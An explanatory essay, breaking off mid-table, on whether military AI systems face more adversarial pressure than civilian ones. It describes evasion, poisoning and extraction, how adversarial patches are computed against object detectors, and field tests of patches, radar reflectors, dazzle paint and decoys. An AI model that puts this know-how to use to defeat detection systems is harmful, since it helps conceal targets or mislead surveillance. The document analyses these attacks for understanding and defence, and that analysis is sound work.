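# Do military AI systems face more adversarial pressure than civilian ones?

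## The claim, and what adversarial pressure means

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a person wrote. The trained program, or model, takes an input such as a photograph, an email or a card payment and returns a guess about it. Armed forces use models to find vehicles in drone footage and to predict when aircraft need maintenance. Companies use them to filter spam, stop fraud, remove forbidden content and answer customers. In both settings, some people try to make the model guess wrong. Adversarial machine learning is the study of their methods and of how designers can respond. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and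 July 2024.

Adversarial pressure is opponents' deliberate effort to make a system err. It is measured by the number of attempts and by the attackers' skill, access and persistence. The harm a successful attempt causes is a separate quantity, called the stakes. Several writers on defence say that military systems face more pressure than civilian ones, or an entirely different kind.

### The case that war is different

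David Danks, a philosopher then at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a February 2020 essay for IEEE Spectrum that military AI systems face more adversarial pressure than civilian ones. Inputs designed to fool an image classifier do not arise by chance in everyday life, because someone has to calculate the change to the pixels or place tape in the right spot on a stop sign. Danks thinks designers are almost certainly wrong to hope that such inputs will be rare in defence, where the other side has "the time, energy, and ability" to build the attack. Armed forces also want robots most in the places that are riskiest for soldiers, and those places are risky largely because the enemy controls them. This point about control matters most. If it is right, enemy control of an area both makes a machine attractive to an army and lets the enemy shape much of what the machine's sensors pick up.

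Danks thinks human supervision is a partial remedy, since no intelligence officer would mistake a turtle for a rifle, as one well-known classifier did. He doubts that it can cover surveillance, where sensors produce more data than people can look at. Alhajjar's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), written for a NATO readership, repeats Danks's central passage almost word for word and cites him, so the two essays are not independent arguments.

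In that argument, Danks makes a comparison with "the everyday world", meaning a world in which nobody is trying to deceive the machine. That fairly describes the conditions in which an apple-sorting camera works, but Danks does not discuss civilian systems that people do try to deceive, such as spam filters.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, use economics to reach a similar conclusion. They argue that machine learning lowers the cost of prediction, which means filling in missing information from available data. When a good gets cheaper, the goods people use with it become more valuable, as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. Prediction is used with data and with judgment, which means deciding which outcomes are worth pursuing and what to sacrifice for them. An army that relies on machine prediction therefore depends more heavily on both, and an intelligent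 enemy will target them. Goldfarb and Lindsay write that "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem." The enemy can poison the data, adopt tactics that the model never met in training, or present targets that are morally harder to strike.

Of these, only poisoned data and unfamiliar tactics put adversarial pressure on a model. Disinformation aimed at a government's will to fight, or at the cohesion of an alliance, is pressure on people and would exist without any AI. Goldfarb and Lindsay also describe their strategic section as speculation. They reason from an enemy's incentives, and neither they nor Danks counts attacks. Before they discuss war, Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that "adversaries or competitors" may poison data, which would apply to a firm as well as to an army.

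Other papers make related arguments. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, contrasts film recommendation systems, which few people have a reason to attack, with national security systems, which have "many well-resourced and highly motivated adversaries". Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, lists corrupted data and spoofing by hostile AI systems among the reasons AI will not end strategic surprise. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, comes closest to saying that the two settings differ in nature. He argues that commercial AI developed within institutions that war may lack, since companies submit to the rule of law while war is anarchic. He adds that war is rare and yields poor training data, though scarce data is a handicap rather than an attack. The article also offers a point against the claim, which is that subversion and espionage work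 from inside shared institutions, so an orderly, connected society gives an intruder more to exploit.

### Content filters on the same list

*Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a policy report from Harvard's Belfer Center, identifies five areas of society that AI exposes to attack: content filters, the military, law enforcement, human tasks that AI is taking over, and civil society. The report does not rank them or offer a common measure for doing so. But it includes civilian uses of AI alongside military ones, and its reasons are partly about adversarial pressure.

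Content filters decide which posts and pictures stay on a platform. People shared more than three billion images a day at the time of the report, far too many for human reviewers. Facebook removed 21 million pieces of lewd content in the first quarter of 2018, and algorithms flagged 96 percent of them. Extremist groups had already recruited through social media and would have a strong motive to defeat a better filter. This would be easier because a picture on a platform is a file whose pixels they can alter directly, without accounting for weather, distance or camera angle. If the attack works, the picture stays up, and the platform may never learn of the attack.

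The report describes three ways the military is exposed. First, battlefield links are too weak to rely on a distant data centre, so drones and weapons will carry their models on board, and the enemy will capture some of them. Second, datasets of military objects are expensive, so different services will share them, and stealing or corrupting one dataset would affect every system built on it. Third, an enemy who has found a working attack may save it for a critical moment, so the defender gets no warning from earlier failures. The report also lists some military strengths that many police departments lack: classified networks, in-house security experts, and the buying power to demand protection from suppliers.

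Most publicly documented attacks on AI systems have been on civilian ones. In their passages on evasion and poisoning "in the real world", Vassilev and colleagues describe cases involving identity checks, phishing pages, malware scanners, a spam filter and a chatbot, but no military case. This is weak evidence of how often each kind of system is attacked, since a company may publish the attacks it suffers, while an army has good reason to keep them secret.

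### Terms

An AI system can err by accident or because an opponent made it err. Lohn reports that Twitter's filter for misleading claims about Covid-19 once mistakenly flagged a remark about strong AI that used the phrase "give oxygen to the idea". A seller of fake cures, by contrast, might misspell the product's name so that the filter misses it. A developer can estimate the rate of accidental errors from a sample of past inputs, because accidents, such as mud on a stop sign, don't target the model's weaknesses. The sample is a poor guide to errors caused by an opponent, who looks for a weakness and keeps exploiting it. Vassilev and colleagues leave accidental flaws out of their taxonomy.

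Evasion means changing the input to a trained model so that the model misclassifies it. A spammer who replaces suspicious words with harmless ones is evading the filter. With images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. If *x* is the picture and *f* the model, the attacker looks for a change *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) is the wrong label of their choice, while no pixel changes by more than a small amount *ε*. The program works out which way to nudge each pixel to make the wrong label more likely, takes a small step, trims any change that exceeds *ε*, and repeats. Lohn used a photograph of a university building that a common classifier labelled "castle" with 85.8 percent confidence. After the attack, the classifier labelled it "triceratops" with 99.9 percent confidence. The attack took fewer than 20 lines of code and about a second to run. An attacker can also use an adversarial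 patch, a printed or painted pattern that is computed to make an image-recognition model fail and can be stuck on a real object.

Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. In Lohn's example, an attacker first releases a harmless program that resembles their malware. The antivirus model learns that such code is safe and later lets the malware through.

Extraction means learning a model's behaviour or contents by querying it many times. A rival firm might send thousands of sentences to a paid translation service, record the answers and train an imitation on them. Attackers often want such a copy so that they can prepare an evasion in private.

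All of this depends heavily on how much the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access has the model itself, including its structure and its parameters (the numbers set by training). Anyone who downloads an open-source spam filter has this access and can privately test wordings until one gets through. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for attackers who also have the training data, and call intermediate cases "gray-box". An attacker with black-box access cannot see inside the model and can at most send inputs and see outputs, like a spammer who opens an account with a mail provider and checks which test messages reach the inbox. This is slower, but recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who cannot query the target at all can develop an attack against a substitute model, and it often works on the target too.

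Three further terms are older than machine learning and have no entry in the NIST glossary:

- A decoy is a false target built to be taken for a real one by a person or a sensor. A dummy security camera is a household version. The Belfer Center report recalls the inflatable tanks with which the Allies drew German attention to Calais before the Normandy landings.
- Spoofing means sending a false signal that a receiver accepts as genuine, as when a fraudster's call shows the bank's number on the victim's phone.
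- Jamming only drowns the genuine signal, as a loud drill outside the window ends a telephone conversation. The person on the phone knows that something is wrong, which the victim of a spoofed call may not.

Decoys and spoofed signals function as evasion attacks when a trained model processes the sensor's data. Jamming is closer to an availability breakdown, the taxonomy's term for an attack that stops a system from responding in time.

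An opponent can cause a detector to make two kinds of error. A false negative is a miss, such as a scam that reaches the inbox, and a false positive is a false alarm, such as an invoice in the junk folder. False positives lower a system's precision, which is the share of its detections that are correct. Causing false alarms can be an attacker's whole aim. The Belfer Center report describes an attacker who makes a security system raise the alarm at stray cats until its owners switch it off. The usual attack on chatbots is the jailbreak, a user's input that gets the program to produce what its safeguards are meant to block.

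### Pressure, stakes and success

The NIST taxonomy measures risk by combining how much an event threatens a system with how severe the outcome would be. This is sensible for deciding whether to deploy a system, but a comparison of adversarial pressure has to consider the two separately, and the attackers' success rate is a third quantity.

The harm a system's failures cause and the rate at which attacks on it succeed don't establish how much adversarial pressure it faces. Suppose, using invented figures, that a mail filter receives a million hostile messages a day and lets 0.1 percent through, while a target-recognition system faces 50 deliberate deceptions a year and is fooled by 20 percent of them. Most of the filter's 1,000 daily failures waste a few seconds of a reader's time, whereas any one of the target system's ten yearly failures might lead to the bombing of a bus. The target system's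 failures are therefore more serious, but this doesn't show that it is under more pressure. Attacks on it also succeed at 200 times the rate, but a success rate depends on the defence as much as on the attack, and the filter's low rate may be the result of years of attack and repair.

The figures also do not show that the filter is under more pressure, because the number of attacks is only one of several measures of pressure. A million copies of one clumsy message may take less skill than 50 deceptions by engineers who have a captured copy of the model.

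An attack can also fool a model without causing harm. Lohn discusses a sticker that makes a car's vision model read a stop sign as a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. The car may still stop, because its laser detects crossing traffic or because it expects a stop sign at a junction. The pressure on the vision model is the same whether or not the car has a laser.

High stakes can attract pressure, and Lohn's contrast with film recommendations is right that people try harder where there is more to gain. But we have to look at attackers and attempts to know how much harder they try, and money draws attackers too. The Belfer Center's list needs the same care, since it includes self-driving cars mainly because an attack on one could injure people, and it offers little sign that anyone outside research is attacking them.

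### What to compare, and what would count as a difference of kind

Six features of the two settings bear on the claim:

- Falsified inputs: what opponents alter, from paint on a vehicle to words in an email, and how well the alteration survives on its way to the model.
- Attackers: who they are, from a lone fraudster to a state-backed group, meaning one that works for a government or with its money, tools or protection.
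- Access: whether they hold the model, can question it, or have to work from a substitute.
- Number of attempts: how often they try, and how much they learn from each failure.
- Share of inputs: how much of what the system sees an opponent can shape. Danks's argument about enemy-held ground rests on this.
- Remedies: what the defender can do besides improving the model, such as closing an account, going to court or destroying the transmitter.

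Two settings differ in kind if one has a feature that the other lacks, and in degree if both have the feature but one has more of it. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) leave both possibilities open in *Prediction and Judgment*, where they write that good data and clear judgment may be missing in war, or present to a lesser degree than in commerce.

A claim that military and civilian systems differ in kind is easier to refute than a claim that they differ in degree, because one clear counterexample from the other setting is enough. The Belfer Center report calls the capture of equipment a problem peculiar to the military. That would be a difference in kind only if attackers never got hold of civilian models. Lindsay's point about the rule of law would show a difference in kind only if courts and police could reach the people who attack civilian systems, and if nothing comparable restrained an enemy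 in war. A claim of degree needs measurements, or at least estimates, on the same scale for both settings, and these are harder to find.

The choice of examples can determine the answer. Lohn's film recommender faces about as little adversarial pressure as any civilian system, while a target recogniser over enemy territory is among the most exposed military ones. Armed forces also run supply and personnel systems, which Goldfarb and Lindsay describe as well structured by peacetime bureaucracy and well suited to automation. If pressure varies more within either group than between them, whether a system is military is a poor predictor of how hard anyone is trying to fool it.

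## Camouflage, paint and printed patterns against image recognition

Someone who wants to hide a truck from a drone cannot edit the pixels the model receives, as a user who uploads a picture file can. They can only paint the truck, which the drone's camera films through haze or rain, from a height and angle the operator chooses. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a printed pattern can fool a model under good conditions. For comparing military and civilian systems, it matters more whether such patterns work in the field and whether real opponents use them.

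### How an adversarial patch works

An object detector is a model that finds objects in a picture and draws a box around each one. It scores each box by how likely it is to contain an object and discards boxes that score below a threshold. An attacker who lowers a truck's score below the threshold removes the truck from the detector's output, though a person looking at the picture can still see it.

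Training an image-recognition model means adjusting its parameters until its answers on a fixed set of pictures improve. To make an adversarial patch, the computer keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the patch's pattern instead. It places a starting pattern on many pictures of the target, runs the detector, and changes the pattern's colours in small steps to lower the detector's score. Lohn's "triceratops" attack used a similar method but spread tiny changes across a whole photograph. A patch covers only one area, but its colours can be as garish as the attacker likes.

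Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked a detector that finds cars in aerial pictures. Simplified, the quantity their program minimises is

*L*(*P*) = *S*(*P*) + *a* · *N*(*P*) + *b* · *V*(*P*)

Here *P* is the patch, and *S* is the highest score the detector gives with the patch in place. *N* grows when the patch contains colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and *V* grows when neighbouring pixels differ sharply. The weights *a* and *b* set how much hiding power the attacker will give up for a pattern that prints well. During the computation, the program randomly resizes, rotates and brightens the patch so that the result does not depend on a single view.

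Distance weakens an adversarial patch because the patch covers fewer of the camera's pixels. A pattern 200 pixels wide at 10 metres is only 20 pixels wide at 100 metres, and colours that were separate blur together. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes a test of printed patches with a phone camera at up to nine metres. The detector's average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed objects and false alarms, recovered from 60 percent at close range to 85 percent at nine metres.

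A flat patch turned 60 degrees away from the camera looks half as wide, which distorts its pattern. Sun and shade also change the colours that the computer chose. In the tests in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), the effect tended to fade with distance, but erratically, with large spikes that may come from the lighting or from losses in the camera. An attacker can't be sure that a patch is working at any given moment.

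A second type of sensor makes these attacks even harder. Ink changes the colour of a roof but barely affects its radar reflection, so radar can still detect the vehicle. Extra cameras can also help. *AD²* (2026) proposes a model for self-driving cars that compares overlapping views from three cameras, and successive moments in time, because an attack often makes them inconsistent.

### RAND's tests on a Jeep, radar images and voices

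*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, is the most detailed public attempt to test such attacks under something like military conditions. It was published in 2022 by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation that does much of its work for the military. In its scenario, US forces search for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted communications. AI sifts all three streams, and people review only what it flags. The enemy could hide the asset or use decoys to flood the reviewers with false detections. Because of time, resources and the sponsor's preference, the researchers studied only hiding, so their conclusions do not cover decoys.

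For the camera test, researchers drove a Jeep around a remote property with dense foliage and open high desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They used three detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead images, and gave the attacker white-box access to all of them. On a computer, the adversarial patches cut detection to nearly zero. On the real Jeep, they had an effect only up to roughly 100 feet, above which the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. In one example from 100 feet, a patch caused the detector to split the Jeep into two objects.

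Zhang and colleagues infer from this that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft would take patches the size of football fields, which would suit only targets that rarely move. That inference is reasonable for surveillance from 25,000 feet, one of the heights they consider. It is less reliable for a small attack drone, which has to come close to its target and will pass below 100 feet on the way. The detectors were also poorly suited to the test. Two had not been trained for desert scenes, none had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch.

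The radar experiment was done entirely on a computer. The researchers trained a detector to find ten types of military vehicle in radar images, then added the simulated glare of a corner reflector, a cheap metal shape about a foot wide that bounces radar pulses straight back. They measured mean average precision, which is the score described above averaged over all vehicle types. Reflectors at the centre of the vehicles cut it from 57 to 32 percent, while reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought it back up to 56 percent. A reflector also makes a bright spot, which might prompt the other side to inspect it with a camera. The researchers did not test larger reflectors, which they expected could obscure a scene completely.

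The audio experiment tested ways to stop a program from recognising who was speaking in Mandarin voice clips. The program was right 82 percent of the time on untouched recordings. A sophisticated attack, which adds computed noise too faint for a listener to notice, lowered this to 70 percent. Plain static lowered it to 56 percent, and a reduced sampling rate, which makes the recording coarser, lowered it to 32 percent. Turning the volume down lowered it only to 75 percent.

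This result is weaker evidence against sophisticated attacks than it appears, because the researchers tested a speaker-identification program with an attack designed to corrupt transcription. In transcription, the attack could produce any text they wanted, and they made a speech-to-text program write "continue forward" when the speaker had said "we plan on retreating". Its real weakness was that it stopped working when transmitted by radio. Zhang and colleagues also mention a newer attack, built for speaker recognition, that succeeded in 70 to 100 percent of trials when played through the air, though in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker beside the microphone.

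They conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies, partly because an enemy often has a cheaper option that works better. This conclusion covers only one family of techniques, and an enemy who uses static instead of computed noise is still applying adversarial pressure.

Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several sensors, but they also describe how this can fail. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a camera, radar and a laser scanner killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, although nobody was attacking the car. By their account of the official investigation, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among them would also have failed. The software reclassified her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash and discarded its record of her movements each time.

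### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues give another reason why a patch could not protect a moving vehicle. Even if the patch fooled the detector in 99 percent of video frames, the detector would still find the vehicle in one frame out of a hundred on average, or about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. They judge that to be enough for a clever program to follow the vehicle.

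A note to the report states that this assumes errors in different frames are uncorrelated. If they are correlated, a patch with the same success rate can hide a truck for much longer at a stretch. In 10,000 frames, or a little over five and a half minutes of video, a 99 percent success rate leaves 100 detections. If these are evenly spread, a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 46 metres between one and the next, and software can link them into a track. But if all 100 come together, perhaps while the truck rounds a bend and the patch tilts away from the camera, the detector follows the truck for 3.3 seconds and loses it for the other five and a half minutes, in which it could drive about four and a half kilometres.

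RAND's Jeep test suggests that errors cluster in neighbouring video frames. The patches worked at low altitude but failed higher up, and neighbouring frames come from almost the same altitude, with the same angle and light level.

Later experiments suggest the same. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers filmed a pedestrian from a car that approached from 20 metres away. The pedestrian was detected reliably when holding up a blank sheet of paper. When the pedestrian held up a patch instead, one detector missed them for more than two seconds straight, starting when the car came within four metres. The length of that gap proves little by itself, since a patch that fooled the detector in 99 percent of frames, independently of one another, would also produce gaps of around 100 frames. The distance at which the gap began is better evidence,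 because an unbroken failure that starts at a particular distance suggests that the misses had a common cause.

Other studies measured shorter runs of failure. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) reports failures in driving models that lasted six to eight frames on average, long enough to defeat a safeguard that waits for three to five frames to agree. In simulated video, *AdvSerial* (2026) found that one pedestrian detector lost the person for a median of about 11 consecutive frames and a maximum of about 29. At 30 frames a second, 11 frames last about a third of a second, a gap some tracking software could bridge. *AdvSerial* still found its attack highly effective against trackers that depend on detections.

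The figure of 3.3 seconds is therefore oversimplified, but correcting it would not necessarily make the vehicle look safer. If a patch fails from certain heights and angles, an operator can fly the drone to one of them and get a long, clear view.

### Physical tests since 2022

Woo and Lee's experiment of June 2026 comes closest to repeating the Jeep test. They laid printed sheets of paper, about 119 by 84 centimetres, on the roofs of cars. They then filmed a side street from a height of about 40 metres (130 feet) and a car park from a drone at about 60 metres (200 feet), both above the limit that RAND found. At the side street, the patterns cut the detector's average score to between 20 and 34 percent of normal. At the car park, the score fell to 21 percent of normal in shade, but only to 51 and 75 percent in two tests in sunshine.

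The height at which a patch fails depends on the camera, the detector and the patch, so 100 feet is not a general limit. Yet the experiment doesn't overturn RAND's broader conclusion. Woo and Lee also assumed white-box access, used an older detector, and outdoors measured the detector's confidence instead of the number of cars it missed. A detector misses a car only if the car's score falls below the detection threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5, it still detects a car whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.7.

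In Woo and Lee's computer tests, the detector's mean average precision was 56 percent without a patch, 20 percent with a random pattern on the car's roof, and 6 percent with a computed pattern of the same size. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the computed patterns, but on this measure the random pattern caused a drop about 70 percent as large. Their outdoor tests compare patched cars only with bare ones, so they can't separate the effect of the computed pattern from the effect of covering the roof. If random patterns work similarly well outdoors, an army with no access to the enemy's model could get much of the benefit by painting them on its vehicles.

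Most recent physical tests are further from battlefield conditions:

- In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), volunteers wore printed patches 24 centimetres square in front of surveillance cameras. The paper reports that the detector failed completely in its demonstrations.
- The researchers behind *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) photographed a patch for hiding a bottle from 40 to 54 centimetres away. In two of the four conditions the detector still recognised a bottle, though it drew the box in the wrong place.
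- The "real-world" vehicle tests in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used model cars at a scale of 1:24.

*VFACamou* (2026), which proposes clothing with computed patterns to hide soldiers from drones, also says that most studies in its field work with flat images and neglect real-world complexities. It adds that people easily notice the patterns from these studies, which is a serious drawback for a soldier.

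The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, is trying to fill this gap with SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a programme that aims to build a red team, which attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. Most earlier demonstrations of such attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could look inside the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). SABER is to run for 24 months, with repeated exercises against autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in battlefield-like settings.

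DARPA states on its *SABER* page that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". The page gives no results. DARPA's assessment weakens both the claim that computed attacks are a grave military danger and RAND's more reassuring view, since both extrapolate from a few controlled tests.

### Striped trucks and tyres on bombers

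Russian soldiers were painting patterns on military trucks while researchers were still testing patches on parked cars. Photographs of the trucks, which had bold black-and-white markings, began to circulate on social media in late May 2026. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified two makes of heavy truck and at least two patterns, one of zebra-like stripes and one of leafy swirls. The paint covered most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres. The patterns resemble the "dazzle" paint of First World War ships, which made it harder for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's course and speed.

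In 2022 the U.S. Naval Institute published an essay that proposed reviving dazzle paint on American warships to fool image recognition. Its example was a model that had learned to associate grey hulls with warships and coloured hulls with container ships. A navy could fool that model by repainting a destroyer.

The trucks appeared during a Ukrainian campaign against supply vehicles as far as 200 kilometres behind the front. According to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Ukraine was using American-made Hornet drones, which reportedly cost 6,000 dollars each. AI may flag an object, an operator selects it, and the drone flies into it. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike.

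Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the model's training images. Painting a truck in an unfamiliar way requires no calculation or knowledge of the model, unlike an adversarial patch, which is calculated to exploit a model's weakness. Nothing in the reports indicates that the Russian patterns were computer-generated. The result with random patterns in Woo and Lee's tests makes Humphreys's explanation plausible.

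Humphreys also expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Ukraine could retrain its models on thousands of images of painted trucks, and Russia could then change the pattern and start the cycle again. Newdick suggests that zebra stripes could even make a truck easier to find, because nothing else on the road looks like that and a drone's makers could train it to look for the stripes.

But Ukraine has to be careful about how far it broadens its models. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that a model trained to find military buses should not learn to pick out school buses. Civilian vehicles share the roads that these drones patrol. A detector that accepts any truck-shaped object, whatever its colour, will miss fewer painted trucks but produce more false positives. The danger to civilian drivers raises the stakes of these errors, but the adversarial pressure comes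 from the paint.

Paint also makes a truck more conspicuous to people, and an infrared camera may not register the pattern. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish version of an article from The Economist, notes that human pilots still fly most combat drones remotely and that the markings would hardly fool them. Newdick guesses that the paint is meant for the earlier stage, when software searches a road on its own and selects what to show the operator.

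Ukrainian officers have dismissed the stripes. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone regiment, promises to hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as". He gives no figures, and an officer at war has good reason to tell the enemy that its camouflage is useless. Brave1's spokesman sounded more cautious, saying that the Russians kept testing new camouflage and Ukraine kept adapting.

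None of these reports measures whether the paint protects trucks, which would require comparing painted and unpainted trucks on the same roads in the same weeks. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian report based on The Telegraph, cites a monitoring group that located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. That total doesn't separate painted vehicles from unpainted ones, and the first photographs of the paint appeared only at the end of the month. The Russians may not know whether the paint works either, because a truck may arrive safely because of the stripes or by luck.

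Russia had already tried something similar with aircraft. From about August 2023, satellite pictures showed old tyres on the wings of parked bombers, including a Tu-95 at Engels air base. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called tyres on wings a "classic unclassified example" of a change that makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. Newdick treats her remark as confirmation of Russia's purpose. Her remark supports the idea that tyres can confuse some models, but it does not show that they ever caused a Ukrainian missile or drone to miss a bomber.

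These cases still matter for the comparison because they show soldiers in a war altering real objects, apparently to defeat image recognition, and changing the pattern within days. Infobae reports that some Russian drones now have dazzle paint too, presumably against Ukrainian interceptors. The methods take little skill, but the attackers are persistent and can experiment on every vehicle they own.

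### Road signs and eyeglasses

Civilian research on this problem is at least as inventive. *AdvScene* (2026) lists attacks on traffic-sign recognition, clothing that hides its wearer from a person detector, and adversarial eyeglasses. The Naval Institute essay describes eyeglass frames from Carnegie Mellon University that made a face-recognition program misidentify the wearer as a particular film star. Infobae describes stickers on a road that led a Tesla's driving software to steer into the oncoming lane.

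These examples all come from researchers, so they show that the attacks are possible, but not whether criminals or saboteurs use them. Such use could go unnoticed, because someone who slips past a face-recognition camera has no reason to announce it, and investigators of a car crash might not think to check a road sign for stickers designed to fool image recognition. Vassilev and colleagues do record real attacks on identity checks, so opponents with something to gain are interested in deceiving such systems.

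Civilians also use dazzle patterns against real rivals. According to Vesti.bg, British carmakers often paint test cars in zebra-like patterns to stop competitors from studying a new design before its launch. Nothing in the report suggests that the practice has anything to do with AI.

Public evidence that real opponents use painted or printed objects is stronger for military systems than for civilian ones, but it concerns cheap paint and old tyres and includes no proof that they worked. One likely reason for the difference is that civilian attackers can usually edit a file instead of altering a physical object.

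## Decoys from Kosovo to Ukraine

A decoy is meant to cause a false positive, so that the enemy uses a bomb or a drone on something worthless, whereas camouflage paint is meant to cause a false negative by making the enemy's detector miss a real target such as a truck. Decoys are easier to study than paint because a hit on one leaves wreckage that its owner can count. But most of the documented hits were mistakes by pilots and drone operators, so they are only indirect evidence of how a model would have performed.

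### What a decoy has to imitate

Sensors detect military equipment by traces such as its look, noise, heat and radio emissions, which Ryan and Singer (2025) call "signatures" in *The Future of Deception in War*. A decoy has to imitate every signature that the enemy's sensors can pick up, but no others.

An ordinary camera records shape and colour, which are easy to copy. According to RBC-Ukraine's *UK sends decoy tanks to Ukraine*, British experts photograph the equipment that Britain sends to Ukraine, print the pictures on special materials and ship them for Ukrainian troops to assemble within hours. Crude copies no longer suffice, because Russian drones and satellites can tell traditional inflatable decoys from real equipment, according to Euromaidan Press' *The Times*, a summary of a report in the British newspaper.

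Plywood decoys look wrong on a thermal camera, which records heat. Metinvest, a Ukrainian steelmaker that began making decoys after the Russian invasion of 2022, adds enough metal to correct this, according to CNN's *True to life but without the price tag* (2023). A gun that has been firing is harder to imitate because its barrel can glow red-hot. Workers at the company found they could produce this heat by setting off a smoke bomb, the kind farmers use against pests, inside the fake barrel, according to Metinvest (2023), the company's adaptation of a Wall Street Journal report. BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns* reports that Russian volunteers make mannequins with heating wire around the torso, under the uniform jacket.

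Radar measures how strongly an object reflects radio waves, so a metal reflector like those in RAND's simulation can stand in for a vehicle. Some radar decoys fly, such as the American ADM-160, a small, expendable aircraft that imitates a warplane's radar return. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes wreckage that is the clearest evidence so far of its use over Iran. Other sensors detect transmissions, and the BBC reports that a Russian firm called Rusbal sells devices that imitate the radio traffic of soldiers' walkie-talkies.

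Behaviour is the hardest signature to copy. A real howitzer's crew leaves wheel ruts, ammunition crates and a toilet, and tries to hide the gun. Ukrainian troops therefore put camouflage nets over their fake howitzers and dig trenches around them. Metinvest's fake radar stations have rotating antennas, according to Militarnyi's *Invaders spend precision ammunition on Ukrainian weapon mock-ups*. Some crews fire a real mortar, remove it quickly and leave a decoy in its place, so that the enemy finds what looks like a weapon where the shots came from. An officer told the BBC that one such display fooled a visiting Ukrainian commander into asking who had ordered the artillery there.

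Ryan and Singer reproduce a list of maxims about deception from a 1981 CIA research project. One of them, Jones's Lemma, holds that deception gets harder as the victim gains more channels of information, but that the victim is more likely to believe a story when the deceiver controls several of those channels. This supports RAND's advice to combine sensors, provided the enemy can't fool the added sensors too. A thermal camera, for example, stops helping against plywood howitzers once somebody puts a smoke bomb in the barrel.

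### Fooling a person and fooling a model

US military doctrine, as Ryan and Singer summarise it, treats the enemy's surveillance system as a way to feed a false story to a commander, who then makes the wrong decision. They expect armies to try to deceive the algorithms too. When software on a drone picks the target, the deceiver may not need to convince any commander.

A decoy that fools people may not fool a model, and vice versa, because the two can rely on different clues. An analyst who sees a howitzer in a muddy field with no tracks leading to it will wonder how it got there, but an object detector might accept even a crude dummy unless it has learned to connect guns with tracks. A replica with a cold barrel could deceive a visiting officer but fail against a model that uses thermal images. A developer with enough pictures of captured or wrecked decoys could also train a model to notice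 small differences that people overlook.

These are inferences from how detectors work. RAND's researchers left decoys out of their experiments, and public tests of the same decoys on both models and people are hard to find.

A decoy maker, unlike the designer of an adversarial patch, needs no knowledge of the model and can work from photographs of the real weapon. If a detector labels a good replica as a howitzer, it has detected exactly the shape it was trained to detect, so training it on more pictures of real howitzers will not fix the error. The detector needs another sensor, information about the surroundings, or examples of decoys.

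### What NATO hit in Kosovo

In the spring of 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force its army out of Kosovo. Pilots, not AI, chose the vehicles they attacked there, sometimes with the help of forward air controllers, who direct aircraft to targets. The campaign is useful here because both sides and the press later argued in detail about what the bombs had hit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) sets out the rival counts:

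| Count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Serbian military, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

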